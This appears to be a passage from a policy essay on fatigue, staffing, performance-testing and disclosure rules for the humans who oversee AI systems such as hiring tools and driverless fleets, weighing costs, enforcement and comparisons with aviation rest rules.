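**Without fatigue and staffing limits, legally required oversight may fail to protect the public.** Lawmakers require human oversight because they expect a person to catch some of an AI system's mistakes. If that person is asleep or has 400 approvals to get through, the public is left exposed to those mistakes. The requirement may even do harm, because customers and managers may trust a system more when they hear that a human is checking it.

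**Employers don't bear all of the risk.** Suppose a second round-the-clock overseer would require 5.25 employees at $80,000 each, or $420,000 a year. If the extra cover prevented one $10 million accident every ten years, it would save an average of $1 million a year, so hiring the staff would be worthwhile for society. But if the company pays only 30% of the cost of an accident and other people bear the rest, hiring saves it $300,000 a year, which is less than the staff cost. It will keep the smaller team unless its share rises to at least 42%.

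Making companies pay for all the damage they cause would be better than regulating shifts if it worked reliably, because each company could choose the cheapest way to prevent accidents. However, a victim may find it hard to prove that fatigue caused a wrong answer at 4 a.m., and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays. Liability also applies only after someone has been hurt.

Competition adds to the problem. A company that hires enough people for proper breaks has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and customers can't see the difference. A legal staffing minimum for all companies would protect the careful company as well as its staff.

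**Other industries already have rules.** A fifth model is the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), which updated the duty and rest rules for airline crews. It shortens duty periods that start late at night, unlike the drone limits on Pilot Institute's list. People who oversee AI have the same body clock as pilots, so lawmakers don't need to wait for AI-specific research before guaranteeing a minimum rest between shifts.

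Fatigue rules for pilots and reactor operators are an imperfect model for AI oversight. Regulators know roughly what those jobs involve and can list the people who do them, while the job of overseeing an AI agent may be only six months old and the person doing it may have several other duties. Evidence from other fields supports rest and breaks for almost anyone, but it doesn't show how many agents one person can oversee.

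### The case against

**AI systems vary too much for one rule.** A 30-minute limit that makes sense for someone watching a live video feed would be pointless for someone who reviews ten loan applications a day. A rule requiring a person on duty at all hours would force the publisher in the earlier example to pay someone to watch an agent that labels old pages and can't do lasting damage.

This is a good argument against a single number for staffing or watch length, but a weaker one against minimum rest, because people need sleep whatever system they oversee. The FAA makes the same distinction in its proposed Part 108, which it calls performance-based. The proposal would leave the number of aircraft per coordinator open but set fixed limits on hours.

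Fatigue and staffing limits in an AI oversight law could duplicate or conflict with the EU's existing limits on weekly hours and night work. But working-time law is meant to protect workers' health and safety, so it doesn't address how many alerts each person handles or whether anyone covers a break. The objection is also weaker in the United States, where federal law generally doesn't limit adults' working hours.

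Fixed limits can encourage token staffing. If a law requires one person on duty, the cheapest way to comply is to hire someone inexperienced, assign them hundreds of AI agents, and record that someone was on duty. The cargo ship Kairit complied with such rules on paper, and its chief officer still fell asleep on watch. Limits also give people a reason to falsify their hours, as some ships' crews have done.

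Records that employers can't easily edit would help inspectors enforce fatigue limits. An oversight system logs who signed in, when they answered requests and when they were inactive, and an inspector could compare those logs with the roster. The inspector could then detect a false rest record more easily than on a ship, although the logs wouldn't show whether the person was concentrating.

A staffing requirement would burden small deployers most relative to their size. Filling one round-the-clock post would increase the workforce of a company with 20 staff by 26%. For Waymo, which probably has several hundred remote agents, the increase would be little more than 1%. The requirement could therefore leave night operation to a few large companies.

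A small company can sometimes avoid hiring a night team by holding risky actions until morning, or by having the system pause itself and page someone. If neither is safe enough and the company can't afford people to watch the system, it shouldn't run it at night. Someone in the road faces the same danger whatever the size of the company, so a fair law would exempt small companies from some of the paperwork but not from the safety requirements.

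**Better automation might prevent more harm than a second overseer.** The $420,000 a year for a second overseer could instead pay for software that pauses an agent as soon as it detects a problem. A law that requires a human overseer could discourage this investment, or keep people monitoring systems after software has become better at it.

Lawmakers can avoid this by letting employers replace overseers with an automatic safe state if they prove that it works. The proof has to cover problems that the software doesn't recognise as problems, because the human is there to catch those. An employer should also have to show that a paused system stays safe until someone arrives. A robotaxi that has stopped in front of a fire station might stay safe for less than a minute.

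### A documented staffing plan

A law could copy the European rule for air traffic controllers and require every deployer of a high-risk system to write a staffing plan. The plan would cover who is responsible for noticing problems, how long anyone may watch or review without a break, how much rest people get between shifts, how many decisions each person makes, and who takes over when someone is ill. The deployer would choose the numbers and explain them.

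Suppose 3,000 people apply for jobs at a company that uses a hiring tool, and one recruiter has ten working days to review the tool's recommendations. At six hours a day, the recruiter has 60 hours, or 72 seconds per application. If a careful review takes three minutes, the company needs 150 hours, which means three recruiters, a later deadline or fewer reviews. Too little review time can make oversight fail even when nobody works at night, and the company would find the problem by doing this calculation before any applicant was harmed.

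A driverless fleet's plan would be longer. It should give the number of remote staff for each hour of the week, include enough employees to cover leave and sickness, and explain what happens if hundreds of vehicles request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. If the plan depended on regular overtime, the regulator would see that before the staff were exhausted.

This option costs little and suits very different systems, so it is the easiest to justify for all high-risk uses. The main risk is that companies will copy a template and forget about it. Regulators should therefore compare a sample of plans with login records and treat a plan that nobody follows as a breach.

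### Performance tests

A law could instead require employers to show that overseers catch enough problems, including at the hours and workloads where they are likely to do worst. This requirement comes closest to what the public cares about, and it lets an employer keep an unusual schedule if it works.

A company with a hiring tool could add fake applications from well-qualified candidates and have the tool rank them low. The company would check whether recruiters correct the ranking as often in the last hour of the day as in the first, then delete the fake applications. A company with a driverless fleet could test staff between 2 and 6 a.m. with recorded road scenes and make sure their answers never reached a vehicle.

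A required pass rate would be harder to enforce on a small company. By the earlier calculation, a company with one overseer would need about 100 nights of tests to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%. A fleet with 20 people on duty at night could detect it much sooner. For small teams, a regulator could investigate further after failed tests, but not treat a pass as proof of compliance.

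Employers also have an incentive to write easy tests, so an independent organisation should supply at least some of them. AESIA's forced-error mode would be a useful starting point, because the provider has to build the testing function into the system.

### Disclosure

The law could let a company staff oversight as it likes but require it to publish how it does so. This would help customers and journalists, and might embarrass the worst employers. It would also produce the data that regulators lack.

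Companies that run driverless fleets should disclose how many vehicles and staff are active each hour, how often vehicles send requests for help, how long those requests wait, and how often staff answer wrongly. The seven companies' refusal to tell Markey how often staff intervene suggests that a voluntary scheme wouldn't produce the most useful figure. A company that argues the number would help competitors could give the full data to the regulator and publish a yearly summary.

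For a hiring tool, the employer could publish the average time per review and the share of recommendations that recruiters overturn. These figures are easy to misread, since a recruiter who never overturns anything may be inattentive or may have an excellent tool. Applicants also have little power to respond, because few will turn down a job over review times. Disclosure is therefore more useful for a fleet than for a hiring tool, and in both cases it works better alongside tests.

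Individual fatigue reports should stay private. If a company had to publish how many overseers said they were too tired to work, managers would discourage them from saying so.

### Limits only for continuous watches

Numerical limits are easiest to defend where the evidence of declining performance is strongest and a missed problem can hurt someone quickly. A law could set a maximum watch length, a minimum rest between shifts and guaranteed cover for breaks, but only for people who have to notice danger without an alert. An employer that wanted longer watches could request permission using test results.

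A hiring tool would be exempt, because nobody watches it live and a recruiter can take a break while reviewing an application. The recruiter's workload would still belong in the staffing plan.

A driverless fleet might be exempt from the watch limit, depending on what its remote staff do. The limit wouldn't apply to Waymo's agents, who answer requests, but it would apply to Zoox's remote staff if the company expects them to notice trouble without being alerted. Waymo's agents would still need rest between shifts, which is a reason to extend the minimum rest period to staff who answer requests.

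Companies would have an incentive to call every job a request queue. The law should therefore classify a job by what the employer's safety plan relies on the worker to do. If the plan depends on a person spotting a stationary car that hasn't raised an alarm, that person is on continuous watch. If the employer claims that nobody has to watch, it should have to show how the system detects the same problem by itself.
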